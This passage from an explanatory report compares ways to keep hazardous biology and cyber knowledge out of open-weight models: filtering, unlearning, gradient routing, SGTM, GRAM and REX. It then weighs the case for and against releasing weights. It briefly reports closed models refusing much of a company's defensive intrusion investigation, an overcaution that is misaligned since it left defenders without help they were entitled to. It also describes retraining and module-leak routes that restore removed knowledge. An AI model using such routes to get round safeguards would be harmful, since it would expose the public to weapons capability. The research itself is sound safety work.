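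The evidence on language models comes only from models much smaller than the largest releases. The models in *Deep Ignorance* have 6.9 billion weights, and Maiwald and colleagues cite work from July 2026 that found the same trend in models with up to 5 billion. Someone might run a model of about that size on a laptop, while Reflection AI's Beam has 501 billion weights. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. It might also piece the skill together from harmless material, which Casper and colleagues list among the field's unsolved problems.

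### Knowledge supplied in the conversation

Filtering keeps dangerous knowledge out of a model's weights, but the model can still use information it is given later, such as a paper that a user pastes in or a search tool fetches.

O'Brien and colleagues measured this with 1,000 questions based on the summaries of hazardous-proxy papers. Non-experts would find the questions hard without the summary but trivial with it. The filtered models did well when given the summaries. Adding one of the earlier defences, which disrupts the model's handling of hazardous text wherever it comes from, largely prevented this. No combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text.

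How much this matters depends on what the model adds. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find a document through a search tool could also read it without a model's help. That is a fair reply when one passage contains the answer, but a weaker one when the task requires finding and combining many papers, which people increasingly use AI agents to do. The reply will weaken further as models get better at research.

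A hosted provider can benefit from the same weakness by keeping sensitive material in a separate database and giving the model access only when it serves users the provider has checked. This doesn't work for a local model, because nobody can check its user. An offline assistant has no search tool, but its owner can still give it a folder of papers. For ordinary users with a search-enabled assistant, refusals and a guard model are still the main protection against dangerous text from the web.

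### Knowledge, attitudes and neighbouring science

Filtering works better against some kinds of harm than others. In 2025, Maini et al. and Li et al. removed toxic and otherwise harmful text from training data. Even after safety training, their filtered models were sometimes easier to prompt into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien et al. retested some of Maini et al.'s models and found that they did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered models.

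O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better for knowledge than for attitudes. A laboratory technique is precise, and a model can learn it only from a small set of documents, so removing them works. A model needs no particular fact to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request. It can pick up these behaviors from almost any text, and examples of abuse may even help it learn what to avoid. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits both sets of results.

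Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering gives durable protection when it covers an entire field of science or engineering, but not when it covers a niche topic. However, a broad filter also removes more useful science. Chen and colleagues found that filtering too aggressively hurt ordinary chemistry and biology the most. When Glarou and Jaggi filtered out medicine, the models' error also rose on biology questions, by roughly a quarter to a third as much as on medical ones. The trade-off may be even harder in cybersecurity, because people who defend a network need to know much of what an attacker knows.

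O'Brien and colleagues trained on English web pages and filtered them with an English word list. A filter like theirs would also miss a dangerous paper written in another language.

### Filtering in released models

OpenAI filtered harmful content out of the training data for gpt-oss, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", according to the model card quoted in Fortune (2025). The altered gpt-oss in OpenAI's worst-case test still did well on questions about biological threats, and Casper and colleagues cite that study as evidence that the filter was ineffective.

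The result is stronger evidence against that filter than against filtering in general. OpenAI has not said how much text it removed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the filter was too narrow or whether a more capable model filled in what was missing. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that companies keep quiet about pretraining for competitive and copyright reasons. In 2025, EleutherAI found no developer that had published its filtering method together with the amount of text removed and the effect on the model.

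In November 2026, Reflection AI partly described how it filtered Beam's training data. It removed duplicates, unneeded personal data and not-safe-for-work material, and says that future filters will target specific harms. It lists no filter for weapons knowledge, which may help explain why Beam did so well on questions about laboratory work with dangerous pathogens.

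## Confining dangerous knowledge to parts that can be removed

If a developer filters dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data, the resulting model lacks that knowledge for every user. To give a vaccine laboratory a model that has it, the developer must train a second one from scratch. Training one model on everything and then removing the dangerous knowledge from the public copies would be cheaper. Unlearning is meant to do this to a finished model, but the knowledge tends to return. Researchers have therefore tried to control which weights store dangerous knowledge, so that a developer can later delete those weights.

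### What unlearning optimises

Unlearning uses two collections of text, a forget set about the unwanted subject and a retain set about everything else. A simple version adjusts the weights θ to minimise

−L_forget(θ) + α · L_retain(θ),

where L_forget and L_retain are the model's errors in predicting the two sets, and α sets how much the retain set counts. The minus sign rewards errors on the unwanted subject. Because errors can grow without limit, this can wreck the model. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, used it to remove cybersecurity knowledge from Alibaba's Qwen3.5, and the model's score on school maths problems fell from 85.8% to zero.

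Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) is gentler, and many studies use it for comparison. It changes the model's internal states by minimising

E_forget‖h_θ(x) − c·u‖² + α · E_retain‖h_θ(x) − h₀(x)‖².

Here h_θ(x) is the internal state at a chosen layer when the model reads text x, and h₀(x) is the same state before unlearning. The fixed random direction u and the number c set the target for the states on unwanted text, and E is an average over each set of texts. The first term scrambles the model's handling of the unwanted subject, and the second keeps everything else as it was.

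Neither formula measures whether the knowledge is gone, so a model can satisfy both while still containing it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) classes most methods like the first one as behavioural suppression, meaning that the model stops giving the answers under ordinary prompting but may still have the knowledge in its weights.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers an explanation for why the knowledge returns. Existing methods mostly change a model's internal states along the few directions in which those states vary most, and later training easily reverses these changes. Changes along directions with less variation last longer, so the paper proposes a method that targets those directions.

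*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) shows that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can bring back material it was trained to forget, so a clinic could restore dangerous knowledge without using any dangerous documents.

Unlearning also damages related knowledge. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, tried to make a model forget single Wikipedia articles. Two common methods erased facts from related articles about as fast as facts from the target article. In another test, fewer than ten steps of retraining reversed an attempt to unlearn the Harry Potter books.

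### Gradient routing

In ordinary training, any example can change any weight, so knowledge of a subject spreads through the model. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed limiting which weights each example can change. The gradient, ∇L(x), is a list of numbers showing how the error on example x would respond to a small change in each weight. In its simplest form, gradient routing multiplies this list by a mask m(x) before updating the weights:

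θ ← θ − η · m(x) ⊙ ∇L(x).

Here η is the step size, and ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. The mask is 1 for weights that the example may update and 0 for the rest, but all the weights can still contribute to the prediction.

Suppose a tiny network has a general weight g and a removable weight r, and its answer to a virology question is g + r. Both weights start at 0, the right answer is 1, and the error is ½(1 − g − r)². With a step size of 0.5, one step of ordinary training raises both weights to 0.5. The answer is now right, but deleting r would only reduce it to 0.5. Gradient routing uses a mask that multiplies g's gradient by 0 on virology text, so only r changes, rising to 0.5, then 0.75, and approaching 1. Deleting r then returns the answer to 0.

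Now suppose the model trains on another text that teaches the same fact but has no label, so it could change both weights. Since r already supplies the answer, there is almost no error left to change g. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. It could give gradient routing an advantage over filtering, because a dangerous document that a filter misses trains the whole model.

The researchers first tried the method on a small network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then redraws the pictures from those numbers. Pictures of 0 to 4 trained only the first 16 numbers, and pictures of 5 to 9 trained only the other 16. The researchers then trained a separate decoder to redraw every digit from the second 16 numbers alone. It reproduced 5 to 9 but drew nearly the same picture for every digit from 0 to 4, so the second 16 numbers held almost no information about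 the lower digits.

Absorption also appeared in a language model with 303 million weights. The researchers routed what the model learned about predicting the word "California" to one position in its internal states. Related words, including "Sacramento" and "Oregon", became associated with the same position, although the researchers had not routed them there.

Removal was less selective in a larger model, which had 700 million weights. The researchers routed 20 virology-related words to one part of the model. Deleting that part raised the error by 1.9 on general text and by 1.7 on biology text used as a proxy for hazardous material. A short round of general training repaired most of the damage. After the researchers also retrained the model on two of the biology documents, its error was still 0.18 above the original on biology but only 0.03 above it on general text.

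### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to confine its knowledge of biology. In each layer, they reserved 64 of 4,096 neurons for biology, along with one of the 32 attention heads, which combine information from different parts of a text. Training followed three rules:

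- Articles labelled as biology could update only the reserved weights.
- A tenth of the other articles ran with the reserved weights switched off, so that the model learned to work without them.
- The remaining articles trained the whole model as usual, including any biology they happened to contain.

After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero. They compared the result with a narrow filter, which removed only biology articles, and a broad one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much less computation an ordinary model would have needed to do as well on each subject. A loss of 99% means the model did only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1% of the computation.

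| Method | Loss on biology | Loss on related sciences | Loss on general knowledge | Retraining steps to restore biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% | 350 |
| Narrow filter | 95–96% | 7% | 10% gain | 325 |
| Broad filter | 95–96% | 67% | 15% gain | 350 |

The filtered models gained general knowledge because they used the freed training time on other articles. SGTM removed slightly more biology knowledge than either filter and kept more knowledge of related sciences than the broad filter, but it reduced general ability somewhat. It resisted retraining about as well as filtering did. A model treated with RMU recovered its biology knowledge in 50 steps of retraining, a seventh as many as SGTM required.

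SGTM's main advantage is that it tolerates labelling errors. In a test on children's stories in English and Spanish, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a model with 64 million weights. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model knew roughly as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. With filtering, the model would have learned from all 144 million tokens. Larger models leaked less, but even the largest in this test was tiny.

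The strictest setting is a poor choice for a developer who also wants a version that is good at biology. Even before deletion, the Wikipedia model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the computation, because so few weights could learn from biology articles. A looser setting raised this to 70%, but deletion then removed less of the biology, with a loss of 88% instead of 99%. The developer therefore has to compromise between a full version that is good enough for laboratories and a public version with little biology left in it.

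### One training run, sixteen versions

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. AE Studio, a software company, did the work with Anthropic. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small group of neurons to every layer for each sensitive subject. If E₁ is the layer's general block of neurons and E₂ to E₅ are four added modules, the combined output for an input h is

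E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + m₃E₃(h) + m₄E₄(h) + m₅E₅(h),

where each m is 1 if that module is present and 0 if it is not. Four modules give 2⁴ = 16 combinations from one training run.

The main test used a model with 800 million weights. Its modules covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a harmless stand-in for specialised code. During training on virology papers, the model used both its general weights and the virology module. This training always updated the module but updated the general weights only half the time. During a fifth of the general training, a randomly chosen module was also active, so that general ability would not depend on which modules a version kept.

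Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the general weights as frozen while the model learns virology, but in this test they were allowed to learn some of the time, so the separation was less clean than that description suggests. Letting them learn improves the full model but leaves more virology knowledge behind after the removable part is deleted.

Deleting modules removed the four subjects about as well as filtering them out, with little loss of general ability. The published figures are most complete for a smaller test on children's stories, in which the researchers removed story topics from a model with 26 million weights. A score of 0.77 means the model did as well as an ordinary model does 77% of the way through training. The last column gives the score after a small amount of retraining on the removed topics.

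| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering, with a separate model for each version | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Filtered model with added adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt, an unlearning method | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The scores for removed topics are high because a model trained on other stories can still predict much of a story about aliens. MaxEnt, which trains a model to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted topic, lost nearly all its effect after retraining.

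The adapters in the table are small sets of extra weights that developers train on top of a finished model. A developer could train a model on filtered text, publish it, and withhold an adapter containing the sensitive knowledge. This approach is simpler than GRAM and worked about as well in the 800-million-weight test. GRAM did better when the researchers switched on several subjects together, because the adapters then interfered with one another.

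GRAM also handled missing labels better. When the researchers hid half the labels from a model with 400 million weights, GRAM scored 0.60 on removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. Its general score was slightly lower, at 0.96 instead of 0.99.

The more versions of a model a developer wants, the more training runs GRAM saves compared with filtering. One GRAM run replaced five filtered runs, and producing all 16 combinations by filtering would take 16 runs. A developer who wants only a public version and a full version would save one run.

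Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, though they trained only one GRAM model at each of the two largest sizes. GRAM's results stayed close to filtering's at every size, and larger models fell further behind an ordinary model of the same size on the removed subjects. They note that the larger models still contained more knowledge of those subjects in absolute terms.

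Larger models also appeared to resist retraining better, but the test was easier for them to pass because the researchers always retrained on about 500,000 tokens per subject. That was roughly a fifth of the smallest model's training data on each subject, but only about 0.2% of the largest model's. Shilov and colleagues needed 92 million biology tokens to restore SGTM's lost knowledge, so GRAM's test shows little about an attacker with a large collection of papers.

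### Moving knowledge in a finished model

SGTM and GRAM both require training from scratch, so they cannot be applied to existing models. Jin and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory designed REX for finished mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains many separate blocks of neurons, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3.5 has 256 experts in each layer and uses eight of them at a time, plus one that is always active.

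REX works in four stages:

1. **Copying.** The researchers find the eight experts in each layer that hazardous text uses most compared with general text. They add copies of these experts and weaken the originals.
2. **Moving.** They continue training on both kinds of text. Hazardous text updates only the new experts, and general text updates only the old ones. The router learns to send each kind of text to the right place.
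3. **Cutting and cleaning.** They remove the new experts and apply a light dose of RMU to what remains.
4. **Further training.** They put the new experts back, train the whole model to follow instructions, and remove them again for the public version.

In the last stage, the new experts absorb most of the knowledge that the training would otherwise restore, and the researchers then remove that knowledge by deleting those experts. The table shows scores on the WMDP questions, where guessing scores 25%. The last three columns show scores after the same training on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, without the life-science material.

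| Model and subject | Original | REX, before instruction training | REX, full model trained and then cut | REX, trained after cutting | RMU alone, then trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2% | 32.4% | 42.8% | 63.0% | 78.3% |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4% | 29.6% | 55.0% | 64.6% | 82.0% |
| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9% | 33.6% | 41.3% | 55.7% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6% | 28.2% | 27.3% | 35.9% | 40.6% |
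| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 58.9% | 26.3% | 29.8% | 35.9% | 51.2% |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 50.8% | 29.4% | 34.0% | 35.7% | 35.7% |

Jin and colleagues emphasise the result of training the full model and then removing the experts, which only the developer can do because only the developer has those experts. The next column is closer to what happens when someone downloads the public version and fine-tunes it. In that test, training on harmless text raised Qwen3.5's biology score from 32.4% to 63.0%, restoring well over half of the lost knowledge. A clinic might restore less because it would train on far less text. Someone training on hazardous text would presumably restore more.

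Much of the initial drop also came from ordinary unlearning. Removing the experts lowered Qwen3.5's biology score only to 62.9%, and light use of RMU caused the rest of the drop. But the smaller model size alone doesn't explain the effect of removing experts. Intern-S2's score fell to 64.3% when the researchers removed the new experts, but stayed at about 79% when they removed the same number of original experts at random.

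The public versions kept most of their general ability but lost much of their knowledge of ordinary biology. Before instruction training, the public version of Qwen3.5 scored 77.2% on MMLU, down from 82.4% for the original. On MMLU's biology and health subjects, the cut version of Intern-S2 scored 68.2%, while a version treated only with RMU scored 85.8%. A hospital might reasonably prefer a model with more medical knowledge, even if its safeguards were weaker.

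For a developer with a finished model, REX takes far less compute than filtering because it avoids repeating pretraining. Jin and colleagues compared REX with nine unlearning methods but not with a filtered model of the same size, so it is unclear how much protection a developer gives up by choosing REX over filtering.

### A public version and a full version

A maker of local models could use any of these methods to publish a version without the sensitive parts and give the full version to vetted laboratories. Anthropic's example is a biosecurity laboratory whose model includes advanced virology, which the public version lacks. The laboratory could run its model on its own machines and keep unpublished research private. The public version could still help with most subjects, and users could not restore the missing part by changing its instructions or filters.

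The maker has to delete the sensitive weights from the public file, since anyone with the file could switch a disabled module back on. Hosted providers can use such a switch because their users don't have the weights.

Sharing the full version with a laboratory creates a new risk. The two versions have the same general weights, so if the laboratory's copy leaked, people could add the missing part to the public model they already had. With REX, putting the experts back raises the instruction-trained Qwen3.5's biology score from 42.8% to 81.7%. A single module from GRAM's 800-million-weight model has about 49 million weights and would take up about 100 megabytes at 16 bits per weight, small enough to share easily. The maker could reduce this risk by hosting the full version, but the laboratory would then have to send its questions to a server.

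A public version, like a filtered model, would still need to refuse dangerous requests. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM, like filtering, to be weak against users who supply dangerous papers in the conversation. Roland and colleagues have not tested whether training a GRAM model to follow instructions or refuse requests would weaken the separation between its modules.

### Deciding what to remove

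Some dangerous knowledge may be impossible to separate from useful science, so developers who delete it must choose between removing too little and removing too much, just as those who filter it out must. Cloud and colleagues hope that routing can ease this trade-off, but they do not expect it to disappear.

Labels are also a problem, even for methods that tolerate missing ones. Roland and colleagues hid labels at random, but a real classifier would tend to miss the same kinds of document repeatedly, such as those in an unfamiliar language or style. If it missed every document about one technique, the module might never learn to absorb that technique. The researchers list such systematic errors as an open question.

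These methods are also unproven in commercial use. The largest model trained from scratch with GRAM had 5 billion weights, and the researchers measured how well it predicted text, not how much it could help people carry out tasks. When Anthropic announced the work in July 2026, it had not applied GRAM to any of its production models and was not sure it ever would.

If these methods do work at scale, they will give considerable power to whoever chooses what to remove. GRAM removed Lisp as readily as virology, and the method doesn't require a subject to be dangerous. Ghosal and colleagues' own method can target individual documents. It gives each of about six million Wikipedia articles its own pattern of neurons, and switching off a pattern removes facts found only in that article. Their example is a newspaper that asks a developer to remove its investigation into a company's environmental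 violations, but the method would also work if the company made the request.

Someone who downloads the public version can't easily tell what is missing, because a deleted subject looks much like one the model never learned well. They also can't restore it without finding suitable text and retraining the model. Makers could publish which subjects they removed, along with test scores on related subjects before and after the removal. They would have to decide which laboratories qualify for the full version. A small university or a researcher in a poorer country may find it harder to pass the vetting than a large company would.

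## The arguments for and against releasing weights

Publishing a model's weights gives everyone, including people who want to do harm, a say in what the model refuses and which subjects it isn't taught, decisions its maker would otherwise control alone. Whether to release weights became a public dispute in July 2026, after reports that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face were among 25 companies and organisations that signed an open letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging policymakers to avoid premature restrictions. On 27 July, Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

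Both sides have money at stake. NVIDIA sells the chips that run open models, several other signatories make such models or build on them, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Amodei acknowledged that some people had accused his company of wanting a ban to protect its business, and wrote that it had never advocated one.

### The case for openness

Someone who has a model's weights controls both their data and their tools. A hospital can keep patient records in-house and keep using a version that suits its staff. *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership*, a 2026 commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, gives the example of a search-and-rescue drone, which cannot wait for a distant server.

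Open weights also help small organisations compete. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, estimated that the computing needed to train Meta's Llama 2 models would cost about $6 million at early-2024 prices. A start-up or a university can download the models and spend its own money on adapting them. NVIDIA and the other signatories argue that this competition lowers prices and keeps customers from being locked in to one provider. But Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open models will do much to increase competition in the market for specialised chips, which a few companies dominate.

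Independent researchers need the weights to study what happens inside a model, or to measure how compression and fine-tuning weaken its refusals. Some need a model without safety filters, for example to simulate how people behave online, including abuse. Researchers also need the model to stay the same so that others can repeat their experiments, but providers regularly retire hosted models.

The signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models to detect and rehearse attacks. A closed provider may refuse to help defenders, as Hugging Face found when it investigated the intrusion into its systems. According to Brookings, Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable refused much of that work.

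Another argument for releasing weights is political. If people can use only closed models, a few firms and the governments that regulate them set the limits on what everyone's assistant will discuss. Kapoor and colleagues compare this power to that of social media platforms. People who can modify a model can set different limits without first persuading its maker.

### The case for restraint

Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He is concerned about models powerful enough to help with cyberattacks or biological attacks. After releasing the weights of such a model, developers can hardly apply guardrails or monitor its use, and they can never withdraw it.

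Tse and colleagues conclude that developers need a wider margin of safety when they release a model's weights. A company that hosts a capable model can reduce some of the risk with filters and account bans. Those protections are lost when the weights are released, so a capability that is tolerable in a hosted model may be too dangerous to publish. A society can also tolerate more risk if it is better able to cope, for example because it has stronger cyber defences or checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

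Amodei's main example is biology. He worries that capable enough models could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while defending against it would take years at best. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. If he is right, giving attackers and defenders the same model would favour the attackers.

He still opposes a ban on American businesses using open-weight models, because the people he fears are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Instead, he wants mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. The tests would cover cyber, biological and alignment risks, and show whether an open model is more dangerous and whether methods such as GRAM reduce the danger.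 He thinks testing would have to include China to be effective, and that China might agree because it also has an interest in preventing biological weapons.

The two sides partly agree. The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. Amodei accepts that open weights widen access, give customers more control and, for some uses, strengthen competition. They disagree about when to act. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", whereas Amodei wants to look for dangerous capabilities before anyone has used them. Waiting for harm avoids restricting models over dangers that never appear, but it is a poor rule for open weights because their release cannot be reversed.

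### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm expected if a maker releases a model minus the harm expected if it does not:

Δ = E[H | release] − E[H | no release].

Kapoor and colleagues built their analysis around the difference in expected harm between releasing a model's weights and withholding them, because an open model may only repeat what people can already find on the web or get from a closed model. Expected harm is the probability-weighted average of the harm that could occur over some period, such as a year.

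In an invented example, 200 people a year attempt a serious attack. Each has a 1% chance of success without a capable model and a 3% chance with one. If a maker releases such a model and all of them use it, 6 attacks succeed each year on average. The number that would succeed without the release depends on what else attackers can use.

| What attackers can already use | Successful attacks without the release | With the release | Marginal risk |
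|---|---|---|---|
| No comparable model | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| A comparable hosted model that denies help to three-quarters of attackers | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| A comparable open-weight model | 6 | 6 | 0 |

In the middle row, the provider's safeguards leave 150 attackers with a 1% chance and the other 50 with a 3% chance, so each group accounts for 1.5 successful attacks. The maker is considering the same model in every row. Publishing it adds four attacks a year when nothing comparable exists, but none when people can already download an equivalent. (The example assumes that the release does not tempt more people to try.)

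Tse and colleagues warn that a series of small marginal risks can add up to a large one. Suppose each later open model raises an attack's chance of success by only 0.2 percentage points, which adds 0.4 successful attacks a year. Each maker could truthfully say that its own release added little, but after ten such releases, 10 attacks succeed each year, five times as many as when attackers had no capable model.

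Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing marginal risk:

1. Name the threat and who would carry it out.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Give evidence of what open models add.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They applied these steps to seven earlier studies of dangers such as phishing, disinformation and biological weapons, and found that the analysis in six was incomplete. The steps are not enough to decide whether to publish a model, because they do not compare the benefits of release with the risk or cover dangers that nobody has foreseen.

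### Does broad access favour defenders?

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in one area of cybersecurity, automated searches for software flaws. Attackers already had tools for this, and defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws in their own systems. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them.

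Newer results cast doubt on that assumption. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, used Z.AI's GLM-5.3 to study security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the model turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. This was research, not a crime, but it shows that publishing a fix can help attackers before it protects anyone. Browser makers can respond by shortening the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it.

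A biological attack can't be remedied as quickly as a software flaw can be patched. Supporters of openness can reply that biological attacks are best stopped in the laboratory. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 that found language models did not significantly improve access to the relevant information compared with the internet. They add that information may not be the main obstacle, so controls on later, physical steps might do more good.

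The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that, by December 2025, models were outperforming PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and solving laboratory problems. The 2024 comparison with a web search is therefore no longer a safe guide, although expert-level answers do not show that a novice could carry out the work.

The signatories also compare open weights to open-source software, where many people can find and repair a flaw. The comparison works only in part, because programmers can read source code and correct the faulty line, but nobody can do this with billions of weights. Amodei thinks broad access is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders. He objects to the claim that it "necessarily" helps defenders, but the signatories wrote only that openness "may be" an important path to safety.

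In the invented example, publishing the model when no comparable one is available would reduce harm only if defenders used it to push each attacker's chance of success below the original 1%. That seems easier for software companies that update their products every few weeks than for a health service waiting for a vaccine.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The gap between closed and open models determines how long defenders have to prepare for a new capability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured it by looking back to the first day a publicly available closed model had reached an open model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

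AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports the institute's own tests. One set had 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. In the other, a model had to carry out a long attack on simulated company networks by itself. Epoch AI has published estimates for several kinds of ability.

| Ability tested | Gap | Date of estimate | Source |
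|---|---|---|---|
| General | About 3 months | October 2025 | Epoch AI |
| General | 4–8 months | December 2025 | AISI, from outside data |
| General | 4 months | May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| General | 93 days | December 2026 | Raschka |
| Short cybersecurity tasks | 4–5 months | July 2026 | AISI |
| Long simulated cyberattacks | Just under 7 months | July 2026 | AISI |
| Cybersecurity | 6–7 months | October 2026 | Epoch AI |
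| Judging furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months | September 2026 | Epoch AI |

The estimates differ partly because the groups measure the lag differently. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grew to 93 days because no better open model appeared in the following 29 days. An average over several months also doesn't show how the lag shrinks with each strong release.

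The estimated gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail closed ones by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but by 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers may be training their models, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public tests. Raschka also points out that closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

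AISI estimated that open models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. That gap later narrowed and has since stayed about the same, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), but the level of skill available to anyone has risen. On three new simulated networks, the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as a closed Anthropic model from June 2026. The risk from open models can still grow while the gap stays constant, because they become more dangerous at the same pace as closed ones.

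None of the figures in the table covers biology, where Amodei's argument is strongest, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cybersecurity tests. Open models trail by six months in cybersecurity, which is long enough to patch a browser many times. The same lag in biology would be much too short to prepare for a new pandemic.

Models that people can run at home lag further behind. GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), far more than an ordinary laptop has. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models from up to a year earlier. The gap for the largest open models matters more for security because serious attackers can rent larger machines. Someone choosing a private assistant is affected more by the gap for small models.

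### What evidence of misuse exists

Misuse of open image models has already done clear harm. Kapoor and colleagues describe several incidents of people using them to make sexual images of others without consent. This was already possible with photo editing software, but a person who fine-tunes an open model on someone's pictures can share that model with people who have no editing skill. The models run on ordinary phones and laptops, so nobody can realistically stop them from spreading. Kapoor and colleagues therefore found considerable marginal risk, and suggested acting against models altered for this purpose and against sites that spread the images.

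There is much less evidence of catastrophic misuse. Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen it on a wide scale, but that this did not prove safety. Even if open models created a 10% chance of a catastrophe every year, there would be a 73% chance of three years passing without one (0.9³ ≈ 0.73). The absence of catastrophes so far also provides little evidence about later models.

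Comparing known cases of misuse between open and closed models would also be misleading, because misuse is less likely to be detected when no provider is monitoring the model. Closed models may have a longer list of known incidents only because their providers monitor them.

The benefits are also poorly measured. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of what advanced open-weight models contribute to the economy, so they relied on research into open science and open-source software. Supporters of release are therefore arguing largely from an analogy with open-source software, and opponents from an analogy with dangerous technologies that governments control.

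### Does one maker's restraint matter?

A maker may reasonably doubt that holding back a model would achieve much if a competitor is about to publish an equivalent. Özcan and colleagues describe how one company can judge a model too dangerous to release while another publishes a similar one with little evaluation.

Withholding weights still delays the harm. In the invented example, publishing the first capable open model adds four attacks a year. If a competitor will publish a comparable model in four months regardless, waiting until then prevents about 1.3 attacks (4 × 4/12) and gives defenders four months to prepare. The maker has to weigh these gains against four months of lost benefits to hospitals, researchers and businesses. The calculation changes if competitors are watching one another, since each may publish early only because it expects the others to.

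Moonshot has adopted a rule that its open weights should not extend the limits of what AI can do in cyberattacks (Maier, 2026). *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the company considers the model weaker than closed ones that have been public for at least three months. AISI's comparison with a closed model from June is consistent with that assessment.

But the rule compares an open model with hosted ones, whose providers can still block and ban people. The middle row of the marginal-risk table covers this case, and there publishing an equivalent model still adds three attacks a year. The rule also lets the limit rise with every new closed model, so the faster a closed developer moves, the sooner Moonshot is allowed to publish the same abilities without safeguards.

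In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) argues that the United States should not stop publishing open models on its own, because other countries would then adopt Chinese ones and American researchers would lose the chance to spread better safeguards. He compares spreading these safeguards to sharing nuclear safety technology, as the United States did with the Soviet Union and later Russia. He also thinks the United States and China could agree on safety standards more easily if both published advanced open models, because each would be accepting comparable limits.

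His argument is convincing for ordinary users and for companies that build on open models, since they would benefit from safer models at a competitive price. It is weaker for people determined to misuse a model, who will choose whichever one helps them most. A safer American model protects against them only if the more dangerous alternatives fall behind or their makers adopt the same methods.

### Who should decide what a private assistant refuses?

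A refusal rule can protect people from harm, but it also lets whoever wrote the rule decide what others may learn. Kapoor and colleagues object that developers of closed models make these decisions alone. Who should make them probably depends on who would be harmed if the assistant answered.

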